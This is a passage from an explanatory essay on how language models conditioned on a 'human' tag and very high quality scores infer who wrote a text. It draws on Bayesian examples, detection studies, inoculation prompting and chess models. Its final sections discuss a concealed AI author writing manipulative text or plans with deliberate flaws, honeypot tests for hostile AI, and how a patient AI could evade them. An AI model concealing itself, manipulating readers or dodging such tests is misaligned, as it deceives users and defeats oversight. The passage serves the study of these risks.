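share of human documents above q = 0.135% × (3/q)³

Doubling the quality divides the share of human documents above it by eight, so 0.0169% of them are better than 6. That is about 1.18 million out of 7 billion, compared with 7 under the normal distribution. The number of AI documents tagged as human and better than 6 is still about 105, so the probability of a human author rises from 6% to 99.99%.

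A heavy tail also raises the quality of the best human work. About one human document in 5,900 now has a quality above 6, and the best of a billion has a quality of about 330. Almost no AI document in the example comes close to 330, so a document that met a request for something even better would almost certainly have a human author.

If people's work gets neither better nor worse on average, the best of the next billion human documents has a 50% chance of beating the best of the last billion, whatever the shape of the tail. The shape affects the margin. Half of the human documents above 6 are below 6.11 with a normal tail, and half are below 7.56 with the power-law tail.

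The AI tail may be heavy too. AI documents come from many systems, a few of them much better than the rest, and a mixture of weak and strong systems has a heavier tail than most of its members. Some users also let a system work for weeks, or keep the best of 1,000 attempts. In the example, 0.135% of AI documents are better than 5. If their share also falls with the cube of quality from there, the possible combinations above quality 6 are:

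| Human tail | AI tail | Human documents | AI documents tagged "human" | Probability of a human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 7 | 105 | 6% |
| Normal | Power law | 7 | 2,580 | 0.3% |
| Power law | Normal | 1.18 million | 105 | 99.99% |
| Power law | Power law | 1.18 million | 2,580 | 99.8% |

If the human and AI tails both fall with the cube of quality, the probability of a human author stays at 99.8% however high the requested quality. If the AI tail falls only with the square, requested text that is better than the best of a billion human documents has an 87% chance of having a human author, and an AI author becomes more likely than a human one above a quality of about 2,300.

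Quality has no natural unit, so the shape of one tail means little by itself. If a rater replaced every quality q with 10 to the power q, the normal tails of both the human and AI distributions would become heavy, but the documents would stay in the same order and the probabilities would be the same. The important question is whether human documents become rare faster than AI documents as we go up the same ranking. Studies of people alone can show only how fast the human documents become rare.

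### What studies of careers measure

Science has some of the best data on exceptional output, because we can count papers and citations. Output is extremely unequal. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) gives two classic rules. Lotka found in 1926 that the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one paper. In 1963 Derek de Solla Price proposed that half the papers come from the square root of the number of authors, so 100 out of 10,000 scientists would write half.

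*Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists* (2009) uses data from six journals and describes papers per author with a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm is normally distributed) and a power-law tail at the top. This fits the physicist William Shockley's explanation that productivity is the product of many separate factors. For example, a scientist who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of eight necessary steps would publish about 26 times as much.

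But this is a fact about volume, and someone can write 500 routine papers without adding any to the far tail of quality. Still, volume and quality do seem to go together. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) divided 21,505 scientists into a highly productive group and the rest, and the productive group's papers did better on every indicator of quality. In every field, total citations also grew faster than the number of papers.

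Those indicators rely on citations, whose distribution has such a heavy tail that one highly cited paper can noticeably change an author's average, according to *A quantitative analysis of measures of quality in science*. The quality of papers may vary less than their citation counts. *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023) derives a heavy tail from a model in which earlier citations attract later ones, and concludes that the number of citations "seems meaningless as an indicator of scientific value".

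Researchers also disagree about whether the most cited people are exceptionally able. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) models a work's impact as luck multiplied by a personal factor, Q. If luck is independent of the person, dividing each work's impact by its author's Q should give the same distribution for everyone. The fitted model agreed with earlier findings about scientists.

*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) accepts that luck alone can't explain why some scientists have hit after hit, but offers an explanation that doesn't depend on talent. It uses the spread of misprints to argue that researchers copy about 80% of citations from other papers' reference lists. If they copy citations to well-known authors more often, those authors will keep having hits even if their papers are no better than anyone else's. The pattern could therefore come from ability or fame,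 but only ability would make the human tail of true quality heavier.

Even if citations measured quality perfectly, the shape of the far tail would still be uncertain. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) shows that a log-normal tail looks like a power law over a long range and clearly departs from it only among the most cited papers.

The shape of the human tail could matter a lot in the worked example. Suppose the human tail is log-normal, with the same share above 3 as the power law and the same rate of decline at that point. There would then be 0.98 million human documents above 6 instead of 1.18 million. Suppose also that the AI tail is a power law. Above 6, a human author is over 99% likely with either human tail. But above 80, the probability is 86% with the log-normal human tail and 99.8% with the power-law one, and above 330 it is 6% compared with 99.8%.

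### Hardy and Ramanujan

On 16 January 1913, Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Port Trust of Madras who earned about £30 a year, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, the letter contained more than 100 stated theorems, not all of them true. Hardy at first suspected a fraud. According to IMSc, a mathematical institute in Chennai, he wondered whether a fraud of genius was more likely than an unknown mathematician of genius.

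Hardy explained his reasoning in a 1936 lecture, published in *Ramanujan* (1940). He recognised a few of the formulas, including one from a 1907 paper, and proved two others with more trouble than he expected. He could not prove several more. He decided these had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He also decided the writer was honest, because "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill".

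His comparison works because in 1913 a fraud also needed great mathematical skill, either their own or that of someone they stole from. Let s be the share of letter writers who have such skill, and c the share of people who would cheat. Let m be the chance that a cheat without the skill can get such formulas elsewhere. Then the odds of an honest author against a fraud are

s(1 − c) : sc + (1 − s)cm

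When m is zero, s cancels out, so the probability that the author is honest depends only on how honest people with the skill are, not on how rare the skill is. If 1% of people would cheat, that probability is 99%.

Once a machine can supply the skill, m is no longer zero. Suppose one letter writer in a million has the skill. If m is 1%, the probability of an honest author drops from 99% to about 1%. Even when m is only about 1 in 10,000, a cheat is as likely as an honest author, because people who would cheat are far more common than great mathematicians.

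Hardy's recollection came more than 20 years later, when he knew how Ramanujan's career had turned out. He also had further evidence, because Ramanujan came to England in 1914 and Hardy saw him almost every day for several years while Ramanujan produced new theorems. A predictor with only a header can't gather more evidence about the author in this way.

Ramanujan's work also suggests what a text by an exceptional human might look like. His notebooks contained practically no proofs, and others had already discovered about two-thirds of his best work in India. One of the formulas Hardy reprinted from Ramanujan's letters was false, though it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum. So a predictor could correctly infer an author like Ramanujan and still give the user a brilliant statement with no proof.

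Other experts may also have missed Ramanujan's ability. IMSc quotes C. P. Snow's account that two eminent English mathematicians had already returned his manuscripts without comment. If raters give some exceptional work low scores, asking for a very high score will exclude that work.

### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize had 7,806 entries. Readers and judges cut them to 200, then 25, then five regional winners, according to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026). The literary magazine *Granta* published the five winning stories in May, and readers soon accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove".

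The AI detector Pangram rated the story 100% AI-generated and flagged two of the other winners as at least partly AI-generated. ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in a test of 75 regional winners since 2012, Pangram flagged none from before 2025.

Nazir denied using AI. According to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026), he said a health condition makes long periods at a desk difficult, so he dictates almost everything to his phone and then edits it. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, decided that detectors alone couldn't provide conclusive evidence. It interviewed all the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files, according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026). In June it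 announced that it was satisfied AI had not written the winning stories, and Nazir later won the overall prize. *Granta* ended its partnership with the foundation.

People still disagree about how much weight the detector deserved. It raised no false alarms on the documents that Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, trusted to be human-written. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls such tools unreliable and biased against people who speak non-standard English. A detector can have a very low average error rate and still be wrong much more often about an unusual group, and few of the documents Desai and colleagues used are likely to be dictated stories by Caribbean writers.

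Hardy could treat the letter's quality as evidence of honesty, but the foundation couldn't settle this dispute from the quality of a winning story, because people write well enough to win this prize every year. The critics also mostly complained that the prose resembled a chatbot's, not that it was too good for a person. The foundation therefore looked for evidence of how the authors had written their stories.

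The Caine Prize dispute ended similarly. In November the organisers cleared the winner, Simbarashe Kundizeza, and announced new measures against AI in submissions (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

### Teams, long projects and the "max human" limit

The tag "human" could also refer to many people working together for years. Suppose one in 1,000 human documents in the original example comes from a long team project, and these documents have an average quality of 3 instead of 0. About 9,450 of them would be better than 6, which raises the probability of a human author from 6% to 99%. Teams also raise the quality of the best of a billion human documents from about 6 to about 7.75. If the request is for something even better than that, the probability of a human author is 99.8%.

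AI systems can also work in groups and for long periods. If one AI document in 1,000 gets the same three-point improvement, the 99.8% falls to about 42%.

A predictor can explain better text by assuming more people and more time, but only up to a limit. Hubinger and colleagues call this limit "max human", the most that any conceivable person or group could do. They suggest it includes any task that a group of highly capable people could complete under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. They think a request for anything fully beyond this limit essentially guarantees that the model will predict an AI author. It is hard to say where the limit is, because nobody has given the best mathematicians five uninterrupted years on every open conjecture.

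A human author can be unlikely even for text that a human could write. A human team might be able to prove a conjecture in five years, but if AI systems prove hundreds of similar results in that time, an AI is the more probable author of a particular proof.

A long project also has to fit the date in the header. A date next month leaves people little time for a breakthrough, but a date five years away leaves more time for someone to build a powerful AI that could write the document instead.

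A user might try to get around this by asking for one year of research at a time and putting each result into the next header. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this makes the headers less and less probable, because a year of research appearing overnight is stranger than the same research appearing after a year. They prefer to divide a problem into parts that separate runs can handle in parallel, although each run adds another chance that the predicted author is a deceptive AI.

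### A world where research is further along

A predictor could also infer that the whole field is more advanced than its training data suggested. In that case the author needn't be exceptional, since many people could be writing documents of this quality.

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the average human document has a quality of 2, the same as the average AI document, instead of 0. If so, about 222,000 human documents would have a quality above 6. Weighted by that chance, these add 222 expected human documents to the original 7. If the number of AI documents stays at 105, the probability of a human author rises from 6% to about 69%.

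This is why Hubinger and colleagues think the possibility limits how strange the predictor's explanations become. In the earlier example, a malign superintelligence had a prior of one in a billion but became 91% likely, because the header had only a one in 10 billion chance of appearing without it. But suppose there is one chance in 100,000 that research is so advanced that such a document would almost certainly exist. The header then has at least about a one in 100,000 chance of appearing without the superintelligence, and the probability of the superintelligence falls to about 0.01%.

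This helps a human explanation less if AI systems have improved too. AI systems are already producing new results in mathematics, so a sudden advance there would probably make the predictor raise its estimate of what AI can do. If the average AI document also improved by two points in the more advanced world, about 75,000 AI documents with the human tag would be better than 6, compared with 222,000 human ones. With the same one-in-1,000 chance of such a world, the probability of a human author would be about 56% instead of 69%. If the average AI document improved by four points, about 1.65 million with the human tag would be better than 6, and the probability of a human author would be about 12%.

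## What trained language models infer about authorship

A network can predict every tagged document in its training data very well and still not behave like a calibrated predictor when a user types a header that labels a text as both human-written and better than anything a human has written. The loss on each training document is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the text, and training adjusts the network to lower the total loss. A header that never appeared above a training document adds nothing to that total, so training does not directly limit what the network writes under it.

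In the worked example, three networks with the same training loss could imitate a human author at very different rates. Among documents with the human tag, the probability of a human author is 84% at a quality of exactly 4, 42% at 5 and 9% at 6. Suppose the training data contains no document with the human tag and a quality above 5, and a user asks for human-tagged text with a quality of 6. One network might have learned that human text becomes rarer as the number rises, and continue that trend by imitating a human author 9% of the time. Another might treat every number above 5 as if it were 5, and imitate a human author 42% of the time. A third might ignore the unfamiliar number and rely on the tag alone, which would raise the rate to 99.95%.

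Even the rare combinations that do occur have little influence, because a network could handle all of them badly with hardly any effect on its total loss. In the worked example, about 297,000 of the 10 billion documents, or 0.003%, have the human tag and a quality above 4.

A direct test would be to train a model on documents with authorship tags and quality scores, prompt it with a human tag and a score higher than any human document received, and count how often the output resembles the work of a human, an AI or a parodist. The experiments below instead test abilities that a network would need to respond as a calibrated predictor would, such as recognising an author from a text or weighting a prior correctly.

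### Recognising who wrote a text

An early hint that models infer authorship came from text-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 model that Hubinger and colleagues used. After writing a bland article called "The future of AI", it completed the closing words "This article was written by" with "an AI writer". When those words came straight after the title, it completed them with "Sophia", so the article itself may have changed the model's prediction of the author. Hubinger and colleagues also considered another explanation, that the phrase tends to come at the end of a text only when the author is an AI. The model's extra training may have made it likely to mention AI authors whatever the text said, and the same prompts gave different outputs when they tried again later.

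Current models are much better at identifying who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave models a single document, with no web access or examples, and asked who had written the prose and who had decided what to say. On 36,427 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were right about the prose 94% to 95% of the time. On the kinds of document where they could be compared with the detector Pangram, they scored 98% to 99% and Pangram scored 98%. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one of the trusted human documents as AI-written. It also flagged 0.5% of a set of newer news articles that Pangram had labelled human, though some of those may have been AI-written.

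This ability is recent. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Accuracy correlated strongly with general capability across the 61 models that had a capability score, so results from the small models in many of the experiments below may be weak evidence of what a frontier model would infer.

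In some of the documents, people had retold a model's story in their own words, so the prose was human but the ideas were an AI's. Nearly every leading closed model recognised the prose as human. They differed more on the ideas. Fable 5.2 identified them as an AI's 98% of the time, Opus 5.5 64% and Gemini 4 Argon 30%. So if an AI persuaded a person to write what it wanted, the best model might often detect the AI's contribution.

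In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human documents, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. When it used this argument for AI prose based on human ideas, its accuracy in judging who wrote the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. A person may have written the original before 2022 and a model may have rewritten it later, so a genuine date doesn't show who wrote the final words.

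However, the date may not have caused these errors. Some of the AI versions were very light edits, which are hard to detect and probably the most likely to keep their old dates. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its verdicts on prose and at most four on ideas, no more than when they repeated the question. The model may have based its verdicts on style and then cited the date in support. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was more sensitive to the dates and changed 29 of its verdicts on ideas from human to AI.

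In all of these tests, the model had a finished text to examine. When a header tags a text as both human and better than any human has written, the model has only that header and a title, so it can't use style to check the tag. A date or tag that has little effect alongside 750 words of prose could have a large effect when there is no prose to examine.

Models also do poorly at identifying authors newer than their training data. When asked which AI model had written a text, Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by 24 models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. An author better than any human in the training data is similarly unfamiliar, so a network may imitate the nearest familiar author instead. For a very capable AI author, the nearest material could include the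 stories and essays about AI whose influence Tice and colleagues measured.

### Information that does not reach the answer

A network can hold information about who wrote a text without using it when asked. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and versions of them further trained as assistants. The test texts were in German and included 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. People wrote some of each kind, and AI systems wrote the rest.

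Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. Given one human and one AI text, a typical probe ranked the AI text as more AI-like about 83% of the time for chat messages, 97% for newspaper segments and over 99% for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often no better than chance, and sometimes worse. The assistant version of Qwen3 8B ranked only about 24% of newspaper pairs correctly, so the features that distinguished AI text pushed its answer in the wrong direction.

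In the chat messages, most of the assistant models treated long words, nouns and difficult sentences as signs of an AI author, although these features were more typical of the human authors. A network that does this might associate a scholarly proof with an AI because of its formal style, whether or not AI systems write better proofs.

Further training as an assistant made the models' answers about authorship worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. The probes still worked about as well as before on the internal states at the words of the text, which suggests that the training mainly changed how the models used the information to answer. In another of Laubrock's tests, assistant training greatly improved some models' judgments of whether negated statements were true.

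When text is tagged as human but is better than any human has written, a model's internal states may matter more than its answers about who wrote it. A base model's choice of words can depend on what it has inferred about a document's author, even if nobody asks it about the author. Asking "who wrote this?" could therefore give a misleading picture of which author the model would imitate. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and a classifier that counted words did as well as the probes. To find out whether a model uses the information when it writes, researchers would have to change the relevant internal states and measure the effect on the text.

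Laubrock also fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who had written German news texts. The judgments improved its answers on the newspaper and textbook collections but reversed them on the chat messages, where the signs of AI authorship were different. Accurate tags in one part of a training set can teach a model a rule that fails in another. A developer who has reliable tags only for news shouldn't assume the model will apply them correctly to proofs.

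These results contrast with the high accuracy that Desai and colleagues found, but the tasks were very different. Desai's documents averaged 751 words, and the models wrote out their evidence before deciding. Laubrock's models were much smaller and had to answer in one word, sometimes about a 25-word message. Model size and newness may not fully explain the gap, because in a pilot study with the same messages, four commercial models each labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI-written. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were judging messages they had written themselves.

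### Too little or too much weight on the prior

Laubrock also added a sentence to the prompt stating the share of AI texts in the study, to test how much weight models give to a prior. When the share rises from 20% to 80%, the prior odds of an AI author rise 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1. The odds for each text should rise by the same factor, because the text hasn't changed.

On a logarithmic scale, the base models raised the odds by only 6% to 51% of the correct amount. After assistant training, five of the six models raised them by 130% to 390% of the correct amount, while the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still raised them too little. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the same weights to the worked example's prior of 2,121 to 1 in favour of a human author.

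| | Odds of an AI author multiplied by | Crossover point in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated predictor | 16 | 4.8 |
| Six base models | 1.2 to 4.1 | about 1.2 to 3 |
| Five assistant models | 39 to 56,000 | about 6 to 16 |

A network that gave the prior too little weight would switch to an AI author at a quality that many people reach, making the user's request less useful for getting human text. If it gave the prior too much weight, it would keep imitating human authors far beyond the quality at which they became improbable, leading the user to trust the tag more than the evidence allows.

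The last column assumes that the network weighs quality correctly and gets only the prior wrong. That assumption may not hold for the base models, whose odds also varied little from one text to another. If a network gives everything half its proper weight, the crossover point stays the same, but the network is less certain on either side of it.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Laubrock's models got the base rate from a sentence, while a predictor would learn most of its priors from the frequencies in its training data. Training would correct a predictor that gave the tag the wrong weight if the mistake affected common documents. The results apply more directly when a user adds a line to the prompt saying that nearly all documents of this kind have human authors. The effect of such a line would depend on its wording. When Laubrock put the human share first, the assistant version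 of Gemma 3 4B multiplied the odds by about 270 instead of about 42,000.

The German texts are confidential or under copyright, so other researchers can't repeat this part of the study on the same material. It is also not known whether larger models, or models that reason before answering, make the same errors with priors.

### Training text that comes with an explanation

A tag can also change what a network learns from the text below it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. In a second run, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, changed nothing else, and removed the instruction for the test. This model answered in English, often in capitals. When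 they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish but almost never in capitals.

In another experiment, half the fine-tuning answers were in Spanish and half in French. When neither half had an instruction, the fine-tuned model later replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half had an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably replied in French.

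This resembles explaining away. If an instruction accounts for the Spanish, the examples are no longer evidence that the model should speak Spanish in general. Similarly, an accurate "AI" tag could let a network learn from AI documents without becoming more likely to write like an AI under the "human" tag. A wrong tag would not give this protection, because it doesn't account for the text's style.

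The content of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned to write insecure code by telling the models that their code often contains subtle errors. A placebo instruction with almost the same wording, but no mention of errors, didn't work. They also trained a small model to answer in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after that training, so whether a name could explain a behavior depended on what the model had learned about that name.

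Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found the same general effect in four settings, including code written only to pass the given tests. Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training were better at preventing the model from learning it.

A network could show this pattern without representing any explanations. If an instruction already makes Spanish very likely, Spanish answers cause little loss, so training on them changes the network little. Tan and colleagues propose roughly this mechanism. It gives the same result as explaining away in simple cases, but it depends on how strongly a phrase predicts the text, which can fail to match what the phrase means.

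Later experiments suggest that inoculation can fail, though some of what they found is what we would expect from any working tag. In one test in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models never identified themselves as Hitler without an instruction, but did so 90% of the time when the training instruction was restored. Close paraphrases had a similar effect. The instruction had asked for answers that a well-known person from the twentieth century might have given, so its return was a reason to expect such an answer.

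A model that reacts the same way to the opposite instruction is harder to defend. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes earlier findings that prompts with apparently opposite meanings can bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a specially made token to mark unsafe training text. Denying that the token applied or replacing it with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied a lot between training runs.

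An authorship tag might have the same defect. A calibrated predictor treats "author: human" as evidence to weigh against the score, but in a network that has learned the tag mainly as a cue, the word "human" could simply make certain styles more likely, whatever the score. The user would then get ordinary human prose with perhaps a few signs of excellence, and "author: not human" might produce something similar.

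### From bird names to the nineteenth century

Models can infer a whole period from a few small facts. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then answered unrelated questions like someone living in the nineteenth century. This inference is sensible for a predictor because someone who uses outdated bird names probably lived when they were current. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

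Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model links a style to a user more strongly when its training data also includes contrasting examples from other users. They put one user's name before each request that was answered with archaic bird names. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these examples alone, it answered general questions from that user in a nineteenth-century style 8.1% of the time. When they added many similar requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for the first user and stayed low for the others.

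Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. If every request for a bird has the same user's name and an archaic answer, the model has no way to separate the effect of the request from the effect of the name. The contrasting examples show that the request alone doesn't produce an archaic answer, so the model associates the archaic style with the name.

To learn what an authorship tag adds, a network probably also needs human and AI documents on similar subjects. If most documents tagged "human" are novels and most tagged "AI" are product descriptions, the network can predict the text from the subject and gains little from learning what the tag adds. Human and AI proofs of similar theorems would help more. But even a well-matched set of existing proofs would not include a human proof that scores higher than any written so far.

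A model can also get a period right and still exaggerate it. According to *Chronologic* (2026), when a user tells GPT-6 to write something from 1884, a model acting as judge usually dates the result to within four years. But the prose tends to be a caricature, with unusually pious women and too many thees and thous. A request for human writing of unprecedented quality could go wrong in the same way, producing text that overdoes whatever sets admired writing apart from ordinary writing. A judge that had learned from the same features might give it a high score.

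The 1884 request is also easier than the conjunction because a lot of text from that decade survives. *Set the Clock* (2024) describes an attempt to make a model answer questions as of a recent year and fall back on the latest year for which it had the answer. The researchers found that year separately for each question and trained the model to state it first. Unless someone teaches a tagged model a similar rule for unavailable quality scores, it could fall back silently, as the second network at the start of this section does, and the user might not notice.

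### Chess models and players' ratings

Chess ratings are probably the closest measurable analogue to a quality score. Each player has an Elo rating, which rises with playing strength, and engines can measure how good the moves are. A developer can put the rating in front of each game, train a network to predict the human moves, and then prompt it with a rating that no player in the data had.

Networks don't always learn to use a rating in the prompt. *ChessGPT* (2023) reports that changing the Elo rating in the prompt hardly changed the quality of its model's moves, and suggests that the model had learned an average way of playing for all ratings. If a language model treated quality scores the same way, "99.99" would produce average text, and the model would infer nothing about the author.

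The way a developer encodes the number affects what happens outside the training range. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the model learns one vector for weak play and one for strong play, and blends them according to the player's rating k:

rating vector = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

γ falls from 1 at a rating of 500, where the formula gives the weak vector, to 0 at 3000, where it gives the strong one. If a user asks for 3500, γ becomes −0.2, so the formula gives 1.2 times the strong vector minus 0.2 times the weak one. The network has had no training on vectors beyond the strong end, so it might play better, play in the style of a 3000-rated player, or make nonsensical moves.

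A text header like "quality: 99.99" has no such formula behind it, so the network has to infer from the digits that 99.99 is slightly more than 99.9. *UniMaia* (2026) is closer to this case because its chess model gets the rating in ordinary language, such as a sentence about an anonymous player. The model generally predicted moves more accurately for higher-rated players, whose play is more consistent. That consistency may help a model imitate the best players in its data, but the result doesn't show how the model would predict the moves of a player better than any of them.

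Chess models can infer a player's skill without labels. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports training a model only on sequences of moves, then using a probe to estimate White's rating from the model's internal state between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. That baseline looked good because most players in the data had similar ratings. The paper suggests that the model's estimate of skill influences which move it selects. A text predictor's inference about an author should similarly influence the next word.

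A model can also play better than the people it learned from without inferring an exceptional player. *Transcendence* (2024) describes models trained on games by players up to a maximum rating, with no ratings in the input, and argues that such models can outperform those players. This is possible when the players make different mistakes. If each of ten players blunders in a different position, the most common move in every position can still be good, and a model that always picks it will beat all ten.

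This suggests a way for a language model to produce excellent text that isn't on the list of explanations. It could combine the strengths of many ordinary authors and leave out their errors, without inferring a superb human or a hidden AI. A pure predictor wouldn't do so by default, because it samples mistakes as often as people make them. A user who always takes the most probable continuation, or a developer who trains the model further, could change that. Combining strengths is easier in chess, where each move is a separate choice among a few dozen options, than in a proof that depends on one new idea.

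Chess would suit a direct test of how a model interprets a "human" tag combined with better-than-human quality. Researchers could train a model on games tagged "human" or "engine", mistag a known fraction of the engine games as "human", and hold back all games above a certain rating. They could then ask the model for a human game above that rating and compare its moves with those of strong players and engines. Because they would know the error rate, they could calculate how often a calibrated predictor should produce an engine's game.

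### Whether such networks reason like Bayesians

Someone could object that the analysis of explanations is beside the point, because a language model is a collection of learned associations and doesn't calculate posteriors. A lot of evidence supports this view, since models behave in ways a calibrated predictor wouldn't. One of Laubrock's base models answered "AI" for 89% of chat messages or for none, depending on which option the question mentioned first. Models also reacted erratically to irrelevant persona details and to future dates on newspaper articles.

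But a network can produce a posterior without calculating one. Its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies, so enough training on common combinations of tag and score pushes its output towards the Bayesian answer, however it computes that output. The objection is therefore strongest for combinations that are rare or absent in training, such as a human tag on text better than any human has written.

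A simple association can sometimes extrapolate correctly, even to levels of quality absent from the training data. In the worked example, the human tag adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of a human author, and each extra point of quality subtracts 2. A network that had learned only these two separate effects would give the right probability at any quality.

The same network would fail if a user added more evidence of a human author. Above quality 6 in the worked example, the probability of a human author stays below about 42%, no matter how many "human" entries there are. A network that just added up the entries would go from 6% to about 98% with the second entry and to nearly 100% with the third. To avoid this error, it would have to represent concealment as a common cause of all the entries, or have learned from many documents where several entries were false together.

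A model that reasons in writing before it answers could work through such a case first. This may help, since asking GPT-6.1 Sol for explanations raised its accuracy on who had supplied the ideas behind AI prose by more than ten points in tests by Desai and colleagues. A base model that continues straight from the header has no such step, so its first words commit it to one kind of author and the rest of the text has to fit.

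## Which explanations are unsafe and what changes their probability

A predictor writes one word at a time and uses every word it has written as evidence when predicting the next. If the first few sentences fit one explanation better than the others, that explanation becomes more probable, and the rest of the text tends to follow it. This is why a predictor that gives a 13% probability to an AI author doesn't write a text that is 13% AI in character.

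### How the output settles on one explanation

In the earlier example with an imperfect rater, 812 documents had the human tag and a score above 6. Of these, 700 were ordinary human work that the rater had overrated, 105 came from AI systems and 7 came from exceptional humans, so the probabilities before the first word are 86%, 13% and 1%. Suppose the model then writes an opening paragraph of a kind found in one in 1,000 of the overrated documents and one in 100 of the excellent ones, whether AI or human. Multiplying the three counts by these rates gives 0.7, 1.05 and 0.07, which raises the probability of an AI author to 58%. A second paragraph that is equally strong evidence raises it to 88%.

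Most runs would open with a duller paragraph, which would shift the probabilities the other way. Over many runs, a calibrated predictor would still imitate an overrated human 86% of the time, because its opening words are drawn from the same mixture of explanations.

If a user sets the model to always choose the most probable word instead of sampling, the output is the same on every run, but it may not come from the most probable explanation. Suppose overrated human documents open in many different ways, with the most common opening appearing in 5% of them, while half of the AI documents open with one stock phrase. The stock phrase then has a probability of about 6.5% and the most common human opening about 4.3%, so the model could open with the AI phrase every time even though the human explanation is more probable.

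A real network may also assign more probability to an AI author as it writes, if its imitation of a person contains slips that it can recognise. Hubinger and colleagues think this depends on whether the model is better at producing realistic text or at distinguishing its own text from human text. They expect distinguishing to be easier, which fits the leading models' success at spotting AI prose in tests by Desai and colleagues. If the slips make each page 1.5 times as probable from an AI as from a person, a 99% probability of a human author falls to 63% after ten pages.

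In the worst case, the model infers that it wrote the text itself. Any continuation it produces is then a correct prediction, so the aim of predicting well no longer restricts its output. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix this for the same commercial reason that they would fix the problem of invented prompts.

### What each explanation leads to

| Explanation | Resulting text | Use to the reader | Possible harm | Could a reader tell? |
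|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental mislabelling | An AI system's work, excellent in some fields | Often high | The AI's mistakes, or its aims if they are bad | Often that an AI wrote it, seldom what its aims were |
| Overrated human | Ordinary human work, perhaps with a hidden flaw | Modest | Someone relies on the flaw | Only by checking the content |
| Fiction or parody | A joke, or a page that resembles a proof | None | Someone takes it seriously | Easily for a joke, less so for sincere-looking fiction |
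| Invented prompt | More instructions or another header | None | Wasted time, unless an AI's answer follows | Immediately |
| Concealed AI author | Anything from a chatbot's essay to text designed to manipulate | Sometimes high | Manipulation, or a plan with a deliberate flaw | Least of all if the author is capable |
| Exceptional human | A real advance, possibly without a full proof | Highest | Honest mistakes, or misuse of the result | Only by checking the content |

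The two explanations with AI authors are dangerous, mainly the one in which the AI author is concealed. A skilled deceiver and an exceptional human could produce the same text, so reading it more carefully may not help tell them apart.

*Conditioning Generative Models* proposes telling them apart by adding circumstances in which a hostile AI would gain by revealing itself, which the post calls a honeypot. In one version, a country's leaders promise to hand over their weapons and factories to any superhuman AI that helps destroy an enemy country, an offer a well-meaning AI wouldn't accept. The user then has the model describe what people in that world observe, and looks for signs that the AI took the offer.

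According to the post, a patient AI could still escape this test by doing harm only in ways people wouldn't notice, such as nudging human culture over a million years. One commenter adds that studying the output of a subtle manipulator is itself risky.

For planning purposes, Hubinger and colleagues assume that looking at a prediction of what a malign superintelligence would write is always fatal. That is surely too pessimistic for a weak predictor, which would imitate the superintelligence poorly. But if the assumption is even roughly right for strong predictors, filtering their outputs is too late, and safety depends on making the malign explanation improbable beforehand.

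### How improbable a request can safely be

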